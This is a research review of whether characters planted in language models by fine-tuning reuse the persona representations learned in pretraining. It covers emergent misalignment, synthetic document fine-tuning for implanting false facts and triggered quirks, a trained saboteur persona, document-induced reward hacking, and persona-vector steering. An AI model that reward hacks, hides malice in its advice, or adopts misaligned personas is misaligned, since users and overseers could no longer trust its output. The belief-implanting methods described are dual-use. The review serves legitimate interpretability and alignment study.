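# Do Implanted Characters Share Internal Representations with Personas Learned in Pretraining?

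## What is being compared, and why

A large language model can write in the voice of many characters. It learns most of them from its pretraining text, which includes the words of novelists, forum users, politicians and fictional robots, and nobody chose these characters individually. Researchers can also implant a character by training the model further on material they wrote for that purpose. The question is whether an implanted character uses the same internal representations as the personas from pretraining, or ones that the extra training created.

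In an early case, *Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) trained a base model on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. According to the descriptions, a chatbot called Pangolin answers every question in German, and another, Aardvark, answers the name of a country with its calling code. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin speaking German. When a prompt later told the model to respond as Pangolin, with no instruction about language, it answered in German. The model could not imitate every chatbot (in the paper's illustrated example, it fails as Aardvark), and larger models did better than smaller ones.

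Pangolin did not exist until the researchers wrote about it, so something in the model must be new. But the model's pretraining text already included plenty of German and a fair number of chatbots, and the new character probably draws on some of that. Researchers can study how much is old and how much is new by examining the model's internal representations.

Planted characters are useful to study because researchers know what they put in and when. A model that researchers have deliberately given a property in order to study it is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Researchers hope that findings from model organisms also apply to personas that nobody planted. The extent to which they do is called external validity. Shared internal representations would be one reason to expect the findings to carry over.

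No published study appears to make the full comparison for a character implanted through documents. The evidence comes from separate experiments on single traits, implanted facts, personas inserted during pretraining, and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

### Where a model's characters come from

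In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. The result is a base model. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, or a story in which two colleagues want the same job, a base model has to track who is speaking and what that person wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use "persona" for a character that a model learns to simulate in pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona more narrowly as the set of characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because persona and situation together predict what they write.

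Next, in post-training, developers train the base model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and adjust it until the Assistant gives the kind of replies they want. The Assistant is the persona that chatbot users mostly interact with.

Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already been trained, usually on far less data. Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra matrices alongside them. This takes less compute than updating all the weights, and removing the adapter restores the original model, so the two are easy to compare. The low rank also limits how much training can change the model, which may be part of the reason if a planted character turns out to have a simple internal structure.

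### What researchers can measure

A language model represents each word or word-piece at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. Information passes between layers mainly through the residual stream, a running total that every layer adds to. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide.

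A list of 5,120 numbers is a point in a 5,120-dimensional space, and the step from one point to another has a direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and jester, and averaged the activations over each role's answers to get a vector for each role. A persona direction is a vector that separates text expressing a persona or trait from text that does not. Methods for extracting these directions differ in important ways.

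Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space this large, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.014, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.3 between a planted character and a pretraining persona would therefore be statistically significant, but the overlap would still be small, because 91% of one vector's squared length would lie outside the other's direction.

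A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large dictionary. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of about 65,000 features on a small Gemma model. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the text on which it is active, or by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations during generation and observing how the output changes.

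A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then applied them to models playing historical figures. They tested whether a model playing Darwin, for example, only asserts that light travels through the aether or also represents the claim internally as closer to true.

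### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona selection model gives the main theoretical reason to expect that implanted characters reuse representations learned in pretraining. They present the idea as one that many others had already discussed. In its formal version, pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, which includes competing hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is then evidence that shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's reply and away from those that didn't. They recommend predicting how the finished system will behave by asking what the resulting Assistant would do.

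Emergent misalignment is the main example. Inserting vulnerabilities into someone's code suggests a malicious or subversive assistant rather than a competent, ethical one, so training on such code shifts weight towards personas who would also do harm in other situations.

Marks and colleagues cite several findings as evidence that the Assistant was not learned from scratch, with representations unrelated to those of the people and characters in the pretraining corpus. SAEs trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version. Features active on the Assistant are also active on characters in stories. For example, a feature for inner conflict is active both when Claude 3 Sonnet faces an ethical dilemma and when fictional people face one. Wang and colleagues found that the feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment in GPT-4o was also active on quotations from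 morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

Lu and colleagues found that the main axes along which roles differ are nearly identical in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B. The base model was processing answers that the tuned model had written, so the similarity by itself shows that the base model distinguishes these characters when it reads them. It doesn't show that the base model would produce them the same way. Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, where they found that persona directions from early pretraining checkpoints still steer the fully post-trained model.

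The evidence for reuse is good, though Marks and colleagues point out a bias in it. Representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers will find them more often. One study they cite did find features specific to the post-trained model, which made up under 1% of the total. These features often concern refusal, false information, and questions about the model's own emotions. Those subjects are central to the Assistant's character, so the number of new features is a poor guide to their importance.

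Marks and colleagues also discuss Pangolin. They think a declarative statement teaches the model about a character the same way pretraining teaches it about the world, and that the model draws on this knowledge when it plays the character. If this holds for implanted characters in general, the model should represent them by reusing directions and features that existed before fine-tuning. This extension is an inference, because the theory and most of its evidence concern the Assistant.

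The theory also allows post-training to teach new capabilities. For example, no pretraining persona knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, and Marks and colleagues suggest that the model learns that the Assistant knows it. Finding new structure in a fine-tuned model would therefore not refute the theory. It would count against the stricter view that fine-tuning only reweights what the model already predicts, which Marks and colleagues also consider somewhat too strong.

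### Three hypotheses

For an implanted character there are three hypotheses worth separating.

In *selection*, fine-tuning amplifies a persona that the model already had. For example, if the fine-tuning documents describe a bitter, scheming adviser, the model uses the persona it learned from the many such characters in its pretraining corpus.

In *recombination*, the model combines traits it learned in pretraining in a new way, and a new name or context elicits them. Novelists invent characters in much the same way, by recombining familiar traits.

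*Separate structure*: fine-tuning builds representations that pretraining personas do not use, even where the resulting behaviour looks the same.

The predictions below are about the fine-tuning shift, the mean difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same text.

| Hypothesis | Directions | SAE features | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The shift lies mostly along one persona direction of the original model | Features that already occur together on a known type of character become more active together | Probes for that type of character work without retraining |
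| Recombination | No single persona direction fits well, but a handful of trait directions together account for most of the shift | The features are old, their combination is new, and the new name or context sets them off | Probes for single traits work; probes for whole characters do not |
| Separate structure | Old directions account for little of the shift, singly or together | An SAE trained on the original model reconstructs the new activations badly, and a fresh SAE finds new features | Probes trained on natural characters fail, while probes trained on the planted one succeed |

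Selection and recombination are not sharply distinct. If pretraining gives a model a smooth space of personas, with a point for nearly every mixture of traits, then almost any new mixture is already in that space, and selecting it is no different from combining its traits. The distinction matters only for combinations that the corpus gave the model no reason to represent.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests such a combination. In one experiment, the model Kimi-K2.6 was trained on 8,000 short stories about humans, half featuring a helpful character and half a dismissive one. In 2,000 stories of each kind, another person tells the character not to do something, and the helpful character responds by talking about bees, the dismissive one by talking about crows. The other stories don't contain this trigger. In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant produced the helpful character's quirk in about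 50% of triggered conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. A system prompt that made the Assistant dismissive reversed the preference. The paper concludes that the result complicates the persona selection model. This is true of the strict version, since presumably nobody in the pretraining corpus is a polite adviser who answers prohibitions with facts about bees. The loose version can treat the quirk as one more thing the model has learned about helpful people, but a theory that can accommodate arbitrary quirks gives little guidance about which hypothesis in the table is right. The experiment fits recombination best, but it measured only behaviour and so cannot rule out new internal structure.

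The most direct support for selection concerns traits. Nadaf had the model process identical responses twice, with a system prompt that described the speaker first as reckless and then as careful, and extracted the directions in which the activations differed. The sets of directions from four unrelated domains had an overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.00078 expected by chance. This structure was present before any harmful fine-tuning, and removing the directions during the fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment from forming. Removing them also abolished the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, so the effect was not specific to broad misalignment. The starting model had already been through post-training, so the structure may not date from pretraining. The experiment also tested only a disposition, recklessness, and a character includes more than that.

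The three hypotheses leave out another possible outcome. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's general ability to represent personas. Costa and Vicente had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48%, so a good part of the increase comes from fine-tuning itself. In a large Qwen model, the activations for different personas also varied along fewer effective dimensions after the insecure training. If this happens while researchers implant a character, that character may look more or less like its neighbours for reasons unrelated to its content.

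### Trait, character and binding

A trait is a single disposition, such as sarcasm or answering in German. A character is a coherent set of traits, values and stylistic habits. The binding is the link between a character and whatever triggers it, such as a name, a role or a kind of conversation.

Pangolin shows why the distinction matters. It has hardly any character, since its one trait is speaking German, which the model had surely learned already. Nearly everything the fine-tuning added is binding, a link from an invented name to an existing ability. A researcher who found that Pangolin's answers activate the same features as other German text would learn almost nothing about whether planted characters resemble natural ones.

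Two characters can share a trait and have little else in common. Even the same model may represent characters differently depending on how they enter the text. Danilov and colleagues compared the default Assistant, four personas assigned by prompt (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and characters in stories that the model wrote. The assigned personas kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and added their own content, which looks like recombination. In the middle and later layers, the story characters showed none of the features that induce Assistant-like behaviour. The result rests on very few features, five in the middle layer and two in the later one, and these characters came from prompts rather than training. Still, the result is a reason not to compare an implanted character who speaks as the Assistant with a pretraining persona who appears in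 a narrative, because part of any difference may come from the setting.

A model can learn a character without binding it to the Assistant. Minder and colleagues added first-person reflections by a synthetic persona, written to a fixed set of values, to about 10% of their pretraining documents, then post-trained the models as assistants. The persona's values showed up on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training only if the post-training data matched the persona, but the match mattered much less on a test of the written values themselves. Someone who tested a badly matched model only on the dilemmas might have concluded that it had never learned the persona. Researchers could make the same mistake with activations if they measure them while the model speaks as an Assistant to which the persona was never bound.

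Behaviour is also a poor guide to a model's internals. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on question-and-answer examples in the voice of historical figures, and the model gave its identity as the figure in 98% of tests. Yet on a truth probe, scaled so that 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 its average for true ones, the figures' mistaken beliefs moved up by only 0.05. A more thorough method, which trains the model on a written constitution for the character and on self-descriptions, made it defend such beliefs under challenge 62% of the time. An emergently misaligned model defended false claims at a similar rate, 56%. Despite the similar rates, the probe score moved by 0.12 for the first model and by 0.28, on falsehoods about historical atrocities, for the second. The two shifts were measured on different sets of statements, so the gap between them is only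 approximate.

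## How a character is planted in a model

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to play historical figures in two ways, which moved its truth probe by different amounts. Comparing a planted character with a natural persona therefore partly tests the planting method. Planting methods range from a one-sentence description of a chatbot to 51 million short passages scattered through a pretraining corpus. In nearly all of them, a language model writes most of the training text, so the researchers have less control than the word "planted" suggests.

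### Descriptions

The simplest method is to describe the character and never show it in action. This line of work goes back to *Taken out of context*, which described seven chatbots, including the German-speaking Pangolin. The researchers first fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on one sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times, but this failed. The model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading.

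They then had ChatGPT write 300 rephrasings of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none contained an example of the behaviour. Accuracy rose to 17%. The remaining failures were mostly failures to act on the description, since even the smallest models could recall it in response to a new prompt. Anyone who measures activations has to distinguish recalling a description from acting on it, because a model that is recalling facts about Pangolin may have little in common internally with one that is answering as Pangolin.

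The link between the name and the trait was also fragile. When the prompt mentioned only the chatbot's company, so that the model had to combine two documents, the best model scored 9%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model for positive film reviews and, much more heavily, for answering in German. A model trained on the Pangolin descriptions soon answered in German 88% of the time, while a control model without them never reached the larger reward. But afterwards the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the trait was no longer tied to the name.

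With this method, a researcher knows almost exactly what the model has read about the character. ChatGPT's rephrasings sometimes added details, but a few thousand sentences are few enough to check. The researcher can't control whether the model will act on what it has read. The researchers suggest that a tougher test would use behaviour with no examples in pretraining.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues applied the idea to a real assistant. They trained a model on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack, meaning to earn a high score in ways the task's designers did not intend. Although the documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, training on them could increase or decrease it. The work is preliminary and concerns one tendency of an existing character.

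### Synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) replaces the paraphrases with thousands of full documents. Most people who use it start from the recipe in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The paper applied it to false facts, such as that bakers normally set the oven to 450°F for a cake (the true figure is 350°F).

The recipe begins with a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. It is detailed because one false claim raises questions about others. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the length of a year might also change. A language model then lists types of document that might exist in this world, such as news articles and textbooks, and generates specific ideas for each. It writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.

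Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same next-word objective as pretraining. They put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document. Without the tags and web pages, the model mentioned the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. After training, many of the implanted facts behaved like real knowledge, but those that contradict basic science held up less well.

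To plant a character this way, one would write a universe context about a person or an assistant and generate documents such as profiles and interviews. The closest work concerns the Assistant. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their Model Spec, the developer's description of how its model should behave. They did this after pretraining and before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which Spec the documents discussed. The documents can also be fiction, such as the stories about bee-obsessed advisers in *Story Imprinting*.

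The researcher knows what is in the universe context because a person wrote or at least approved it. But nobody reads all 40,000 documents, and they repeat the habits of the model that wrote them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that its synthetic data contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times. The team now gives the generator random names and a list of things to avoid. If the documents about a planted character keep mentioning the same invented colleague, part of the fine-tuning shift will represent her.

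Apollo's team also found that their models could answer direct questions about the implanted facts but often did not use them while doing a task. To fix this, they dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages, both of which Slocum and colleagues had added to stop the facts from leaking. They also wrote documents that resembled the eventual test. Pasting the test's prompts in front of the training documents worked best, but it badly damaged some models' ability to chat.

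These choices can strongly affect the results of a study of activations. If the model has learned to associate a character with a tag, the character may hardly show up on ordinary text, while the same character trained without the tag may show up everywhere. The size of the fine-tuning shift would then depend on formatting as much as on the character. If the training documents contain the test prompts, a strong effect on the test is weak evidence of how the model represents the character elsewhere.

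SDF also has side effects. One of Apollo's models trailed off into gibberish in 2% to 10% of its answers, and Apollo's SDF models scored lower on standard capability tests. *What happens when you train models on false facts* found that a model with 3 billion parameters also changed its beliefs on control topics, which should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model's beliefs on those topics changed less, but it did not always apply the new belief to related questions.

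### Biographical facts

A researcher can also give the model clues to the identity of someone it learned about in pretraining. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote questions and first-person answers about a historical figure's life, never giving the name, and put up to 32 of them in the prompt. The more facts they included, the more often the model took on the figure's identity. Neutral facts of the same length and facts mixed from different figures did not reproduce the effect on the truth probe, so that effect depended on the facts pointing to one person.

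These facts were in the prompt, so the model's weights did not change and no character was planted in the strict sense. Fine-tuning on the same facts would plant the character, but the model would then have to combine clues from separate training examples. This was hard for the models in the Pangolin experiments even with two documents, although those models were from 2023 or earlier.

This method is useful because the researcher knows which natural persona to compare with the implanted character, but the clues also call up everything else the model associates with that person. Thirty-two facts about Darwin's life may bring in his theories, his prose style and the outlook of an educated Victorian. To separate the individual from the period, Sturgeon and colleagues included five generic characters from the same eras alongside ten real figures.

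The researchers fine-tuned on 300 questions per figure, with answers that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in character, so the model learned Darwin as Claude plays him. With a system prompt alone, the original model already identified itself as the figure every time. Fine-tuning raised an AI judge's rating of how in-character the answers to open-ended questions were from 59 to 87 out of 100. But the researchers also gave the fine-tuned models the system prompt during testing, so activations recorded then mix the prompted character with the planted one. Separating the two would require running the original model with the same prompt and subtracting its activations.

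### Character training from a constitution

Companies that build chatbots train their assistants to have a particular character, but they publish few details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of the procedure. They gave three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven personas each, including sarcastic, poetic and loving personas and a saboteur that hides malice in its advice.

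The procedure starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution includes a statement that it isn't afraid to tease gently. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution and answers prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, then makes the small model more likely to give the larger model's answers and less likely to give its own.

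Next, the small model generates more training data about itself. It writes 10,000 responses to prompts that ask it to reflect on its character, for example by writing a Wikipedia-style biography. It also generates 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. This data is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. In one biography, a Llama model with the nonchalant persona wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

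This second stage made the characters more robust. Maiya and colleagues had each trained model continue a conversation that its untrained version had begun in the ordinary helpful style, and used a classifier to identify the persona from the new reply. For Llama, the classifier's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.79 after the first stage to 0.95 after both. The score also rose for the other two models.

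The researcher knows the constitution in advance but not the character that training will produce. Maiya and colleagues rewrote their constitutions after seeing how early models behaved, so even the constitutions are partly a result of the experiment. Anyone can read the self-written biographies, but nobody chose their contents. In the first stage, the preferred answers always come from GLM and the rejected ones from the small model, so training can pick up general differences between the two models along with the persona. All eleven personas share the same teacher, so subtracting their average shift should remove some of this confound.

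Training a character also changes traits and abilities that its description doesn't mention. The constitutions list only desired traits, yet the models became less inclined to show the opposite ones. For the saboteur, Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 67% to 54%, probably because the constitution tells it to mislead people and many of its training answers were subtly wrong. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) tested this effect directly. It drew on the idea from cognitive therapy that one core belief, such as being unlovable, shapes how a person reacts, what they notice and how they explain events. The researchers trained models only on immediate reactions stemming from one such belief. On an inventory of 96 situations written by clinicians, the belief also appeared in the other areas, as the theory predicted. *The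 Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a case from OpenAI in which a quirk trained into one persona spread throughout a deployed model.

Maiya and colleagues offered each of three models pairs from a list of about 150 traits and recorded which trait it chose to display. The average correlation between the models' trait rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. This shows that the models' preferences became more alike, but it does not show that the models share an internal structure, because quite different internal changes could have produced those preferences.

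### Planting during pretraining

The methods described so far all add the character after pretraining. Minder and colleagues added theirs during pretraining. A Qwen model wrote the persona's first-person reflections, following a constitution with 35 articles on subjects such as honesty and autonomy. The reflections average 53 tokens (words or word-pieces) and cite the articles that apply. Minder and colleagues inserted them into every document that a classifier had flagged as harmful and into an equal amount of harmless text. The reflections make up only 0.55% of the training text.

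Each reflection appears at a random point in its document, after a special marker that later also opens the Assistant's turn in a chat. The generator used only the text before that point, and the training setup prevented the model from using the reflection to predict the rest of the document. The model could therefore learn from the original documents much as it would have without the reflections.

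The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. At each size, one version had the reflections throughout pretraining (early insertion), one had them only in a final stage (late), one had them in both (double), and a control had none. All versions then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the persona's voice, so the control was exposed to the character only in fine-tuning. The models are therefore well suited to comparing a character learned in pretraining with the same character added afterwards.

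On multiple-choice questions about the constitution, where guessing would score 25%, the larger model with early insertion scored 67% and the control 55%. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, it chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the control. Late insertion had little effect on either test. Double insertion did about as well as early insertion. Both versions with late-stage reflections were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In the smaller model, early insertion still improved scores on the constitution questions, but the gain on the dilemmas was only 2 points. The confidence intervals do not account for differences between training runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

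Most of the difference appeared only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, the larger model with early insertion scored 52% on the constitution test and the control scored 49%, which is not a significant difference. However, the pretrained models received these questions as plain text, while in training the persona's words had always followed its marker, so the questions may not have elicited the persona.

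Minder and colleagues tested more directly what carries over from pretraining. They chose five articles and, for each in turn, removed every post-training example that cited it. The early-insertion model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the control never did. This means part of the character reached the Assistant without being in the fine-tuning data. However, citing an article is a small part of a character, and the model cited only four of the five missing articles.

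These all measure behaviour, not activations. Minder and colleagues came closest to an internal test when they removed the direction that controls refusal. All the models became easy to jailbreak, but those with early insertion still did better on the constitution and the dilemmas. Their values apparently do not depend on that one direction, but the experiment does not show where in the model those values are represented.

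The researchers know when the character was added, and they have a matching model without it, which nobody has for a natural persona. They know much less about the text used to train it. Six reviewers read a total of 83 sample reflections during development, and an automatic judge guided the rest of the work. The training data still contains leftovers from abandoned experiments. About a tenth of the reflections mention an invented fact about the persona's identity, and the post-training conversations sometimes call the persona Cato.

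### Known and invented characters

The pretraining corpus includes text about Darwin, so a researcher can measure how the model represents him before fine-tuning and check whether the planted Darwin looks the same. Pangolin and the Cato in Minder and colleagues' work are invented, so they have no original to measure. The researcher has to compare them with natural personas that seem similar, such as other chatbots or principled advisers, and the answer will depend on that choice. An invented character's name can also carry associations from pretraining. The model was probably trained on text about the Roman senator Cato the Younger, who was famous for his moral rigidity. Most of Maiya and colleagues' personas fall between these two cases. For example, the pretraining corpus includes many sarcastic people but no single sarcastic assistant that could serve as the original.

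A known character such as Darwin allows a cleaner comparison, but it is also an easier test. Fine-tuning may only need to point the model to what it already learned about Darwin, in which case a match is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence about characters that researchers invent. A match for an invented character would be more informative, but a mismatch could mean either that fine-tuning created a new representation or that the researcher compared the character with the wrong persona.

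Researchers could avoid this problem by planting a known character with some changes. Slocum and colleagues sorted their false facts by how strongly they contradict what the model learned in pretraining, from events too recent to appear in its training data to a false law of gravity. Researchers could grade characters the same way, from a Darwin with an invented hobby to a Darwin who rejects natural selection. Only the unaltered traits would have a counterpart in the original model, so a researcher could compare them with the altered traits within a single character.

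## Measuring the persona directions a model learns in pretraining

To find out whether an implanted Darwin matches the Darwin a model learned in pretraining, researchers first have to measure the pretrained one. They usually measure personas with persona directions, which are vectors in the model's activation space. Nearly all published directions describe a single trait, such as evil or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), rather than a person. These directions are easy to extract, and adding one to a model's activations usually changes its behaviour as expected. But the vectors for the same trait in the same model can be quite different, depending on the training checkpoint, the style of the prompts and the character the model is playing.

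### Extracting a direction

Most researchers follow the recipe in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which studied two instruction-tuned models. The researcher supplies a trait and a short definition, and an automated pipeline writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The model answers questions under both kinds of prompt. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers:

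v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the mean activation at one chosen layer over answers that show the trait, and h̄⁻ is the mean over answers that show its opposite. Subtracting h̄⁻ from h̄⁺ removes what the two sets have in common. For example, if both sets answer questions about lost wallets and career advice, the subtraction removes those topics and leaves mostly the difference in attitude.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, the researchers combined five pairs of opposing descriptions of each trait with 20 situations, and the model continued each prompt for up to 64 tokens. GPT-4.1-mini scored every continuation from 0 to 100 on whether it expressed the intended persona and, separately, on coherence. The researchers kept only continuations that scored above 50 on both, because a model often fails to express the persona and including those failures would make the difference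 between opposing personas less clear. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each remaining continuation, and then over continuations.

The result depends little on the judge. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with a DeepSeek model produced vectors with cosine similarities of at least 0.93 to the originals. Human raters agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 91% of the time, but they only saw easy pairs, in which GPT-4.1-mini had scored one response below 20 and the other above 70.

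A persona vector also depends on which tokens it is computed from. *Persona Matters* (2026) computed three versions of each vector, from the whole prompt, the last token of the prompt and the whole response, and used the response version in its experiments. Averaging over the response measures the model while it writes in character, but the result also reflects the words themselves, since an evil answer contains different words from a kind one. Nadaf's experiment on recklessness avoided this problem by having the model process identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker.

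The researcher also has to pick a layer. *Persona Matters* used one about halfway through each model because earlier work had found that middle layers are best for steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that each trait's vectors change sharply at certain layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so two directions are comparable only if they come from the same layer. These changes seem specific to personas, since activations on general text changed sharply at different layers or, in Llama, not at all.

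The best layer for steering may not be the best one for comparing characters. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that, in several pretrained models, personas with different ethical and political views had very different activations only in the last third of the layers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found that a direction for Gemma-3-27B's preferences steered the model's choices best at layer 23 but predicted them best at layer 32.

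Finally, the researcher checks the direction by steering with it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used this rule at every token of the response:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation, ‖v‖ is the length of the direction, μ is the average length of an activation at that layer, and c sets the strength. With c = 0.5, for example, the researcher adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. If the trait then appears in answers to neutral questions, the direction has a causal effect on behaviour.

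### Base models and Alex

An instruction-tuned model will play an evil character if instructed to in its system prompt, but a base model has no training in following system prompts and treats them as text to continue. To extract directions from base models, Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompts as third-person descriptions of a man called Alex. In one version, Alex acts "with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm", and in the opposite version he has a strong ethical compass. They also turned each question into an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".

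This change lets researchers measure a persona before any post-training, which a comparison with implanted characters requires. However, the model is now predicting what someone else would do, while an implanted character usually speaks for itself as the Assistant. This difference in setting could explain part of any mismatch, as with the story characters that Danilov and colleagues studied.

### When the directions form

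The developers of OLMo-3-7B released checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried to extract directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 of them, taken between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens. The first usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or 13 billion tokens. The directions may have existed earlier, but the earlier checkpoints could not produce coherent text that expressed a trait, so there was nothing to average.

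The evil direction was already close to its full steering strength at this point. The humorous direction had little effect even at the end of pretraining, which the researchers attribute to humour being a harder skill. After 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model continued a sentence about how Alex deals with business competitors by writing that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil direction added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. The humorous direction turned a question about refrigerators into a muddled exchange over whether a freezer is an icebox, which the judge scored 40 out of 100.

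The researchers also steered with random directions of the same length, and with vectors computed from the same continuations after shuffling the trait labels. Neither increased the traits. The real directions had 3 to 10 times as much effect as these controls, so general disruption of the model does not explain the results.

The early directions produce the traits, but they are far from the final directions. The earliest extractable direction has a cosine of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining. The cosine then rises steadily, with most of the change early in training. Such different vectors may produce the same trait because the steering is strong. For three of the four traits, the researchers used c = 0.5 on OLMo's pretraining checkpoints, and at that strength a vector with a cosine of 0.3 still moves the activations along the final direction by 15% of their typical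 length. A trait may also have many directions, each of which produces a slightly different version of it.

There is some evidence that the trait a persona direction represents changes during pretraining. A language model sorted the evil continuations by motive, using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister, and sadism became more common early in pretraining. The sycophantic continuations also changed, and fewer of them avoided a problem by being indirect. A study of an implanted character should therefore take its reference direction from the checkpoint where fine-tuning began, since a direction from an earlier checkpoint may represent a somewhat different trait.

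### Do they survive post-training?

Even directions from very early in pretraining steered the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, though later ones had stronger effects. The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, weakened only the effect of the impolite direction. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic directions, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, made little further difference.

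They repeated the work on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data and a different tokenizer. Its first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, so they could not test whether the directions form as early as in OLMo. The directions were already present at that checkpoint and changed less afterwards. Most of them also steered the post-trained Apertus. The exception was evil, for which directions from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect.

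The researchers conclude that post-training inherits persona directions from pretraining and mainly adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. This is probably right for most of the traits they tested, but steering alone can't establish it. A direction can push a post-trained model towards rudeness even if the model uses a different direction when it is rude without steering. A direct check would be to extract the trait's direction again from the post-trained model and compare it with the pretraining direction. The published cosines compare only pretraining checkpoints with each other. The failure with evil on Apertus is also a reason for caution, because evil is the trait that researchers most often study in misaligned models.

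If a natural persona direction has a weak effect on a model fine-tuned to take on a character, the original post-training may be the cause. Running the same test on the model before the character was added would show whether it is.

### The prompts change the direction

Pretraining text presents characters in many forms besides descriptions like those of Alex. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the evil direction from dialogues, in which the model read a few examples and then wrote Alex's next line, and from short stories, which it continued in the manner of earlier ones. Descriptions were the most efficient, with about 72% of pairs passing the judge's filter, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues.

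For the same trait in the same model, the three directions had pairwise cosines below 0.5. Yet each could steer text in the other formats. Without steering, OLMo's continuations averaged less than 2 out of 100 for evil. In dialogues, the dialogue direction raised that score by 19 points, the description direction by 21, and the story direction by 25. In stories, the increases were only 4 to 7 points, and the smallest was not statistically significant. Individual answers varied so much that the ranking of the three directions means little. On Apertus, the cosines were again below 0.5, but the most effective direction for each format was the one extracted from that format.

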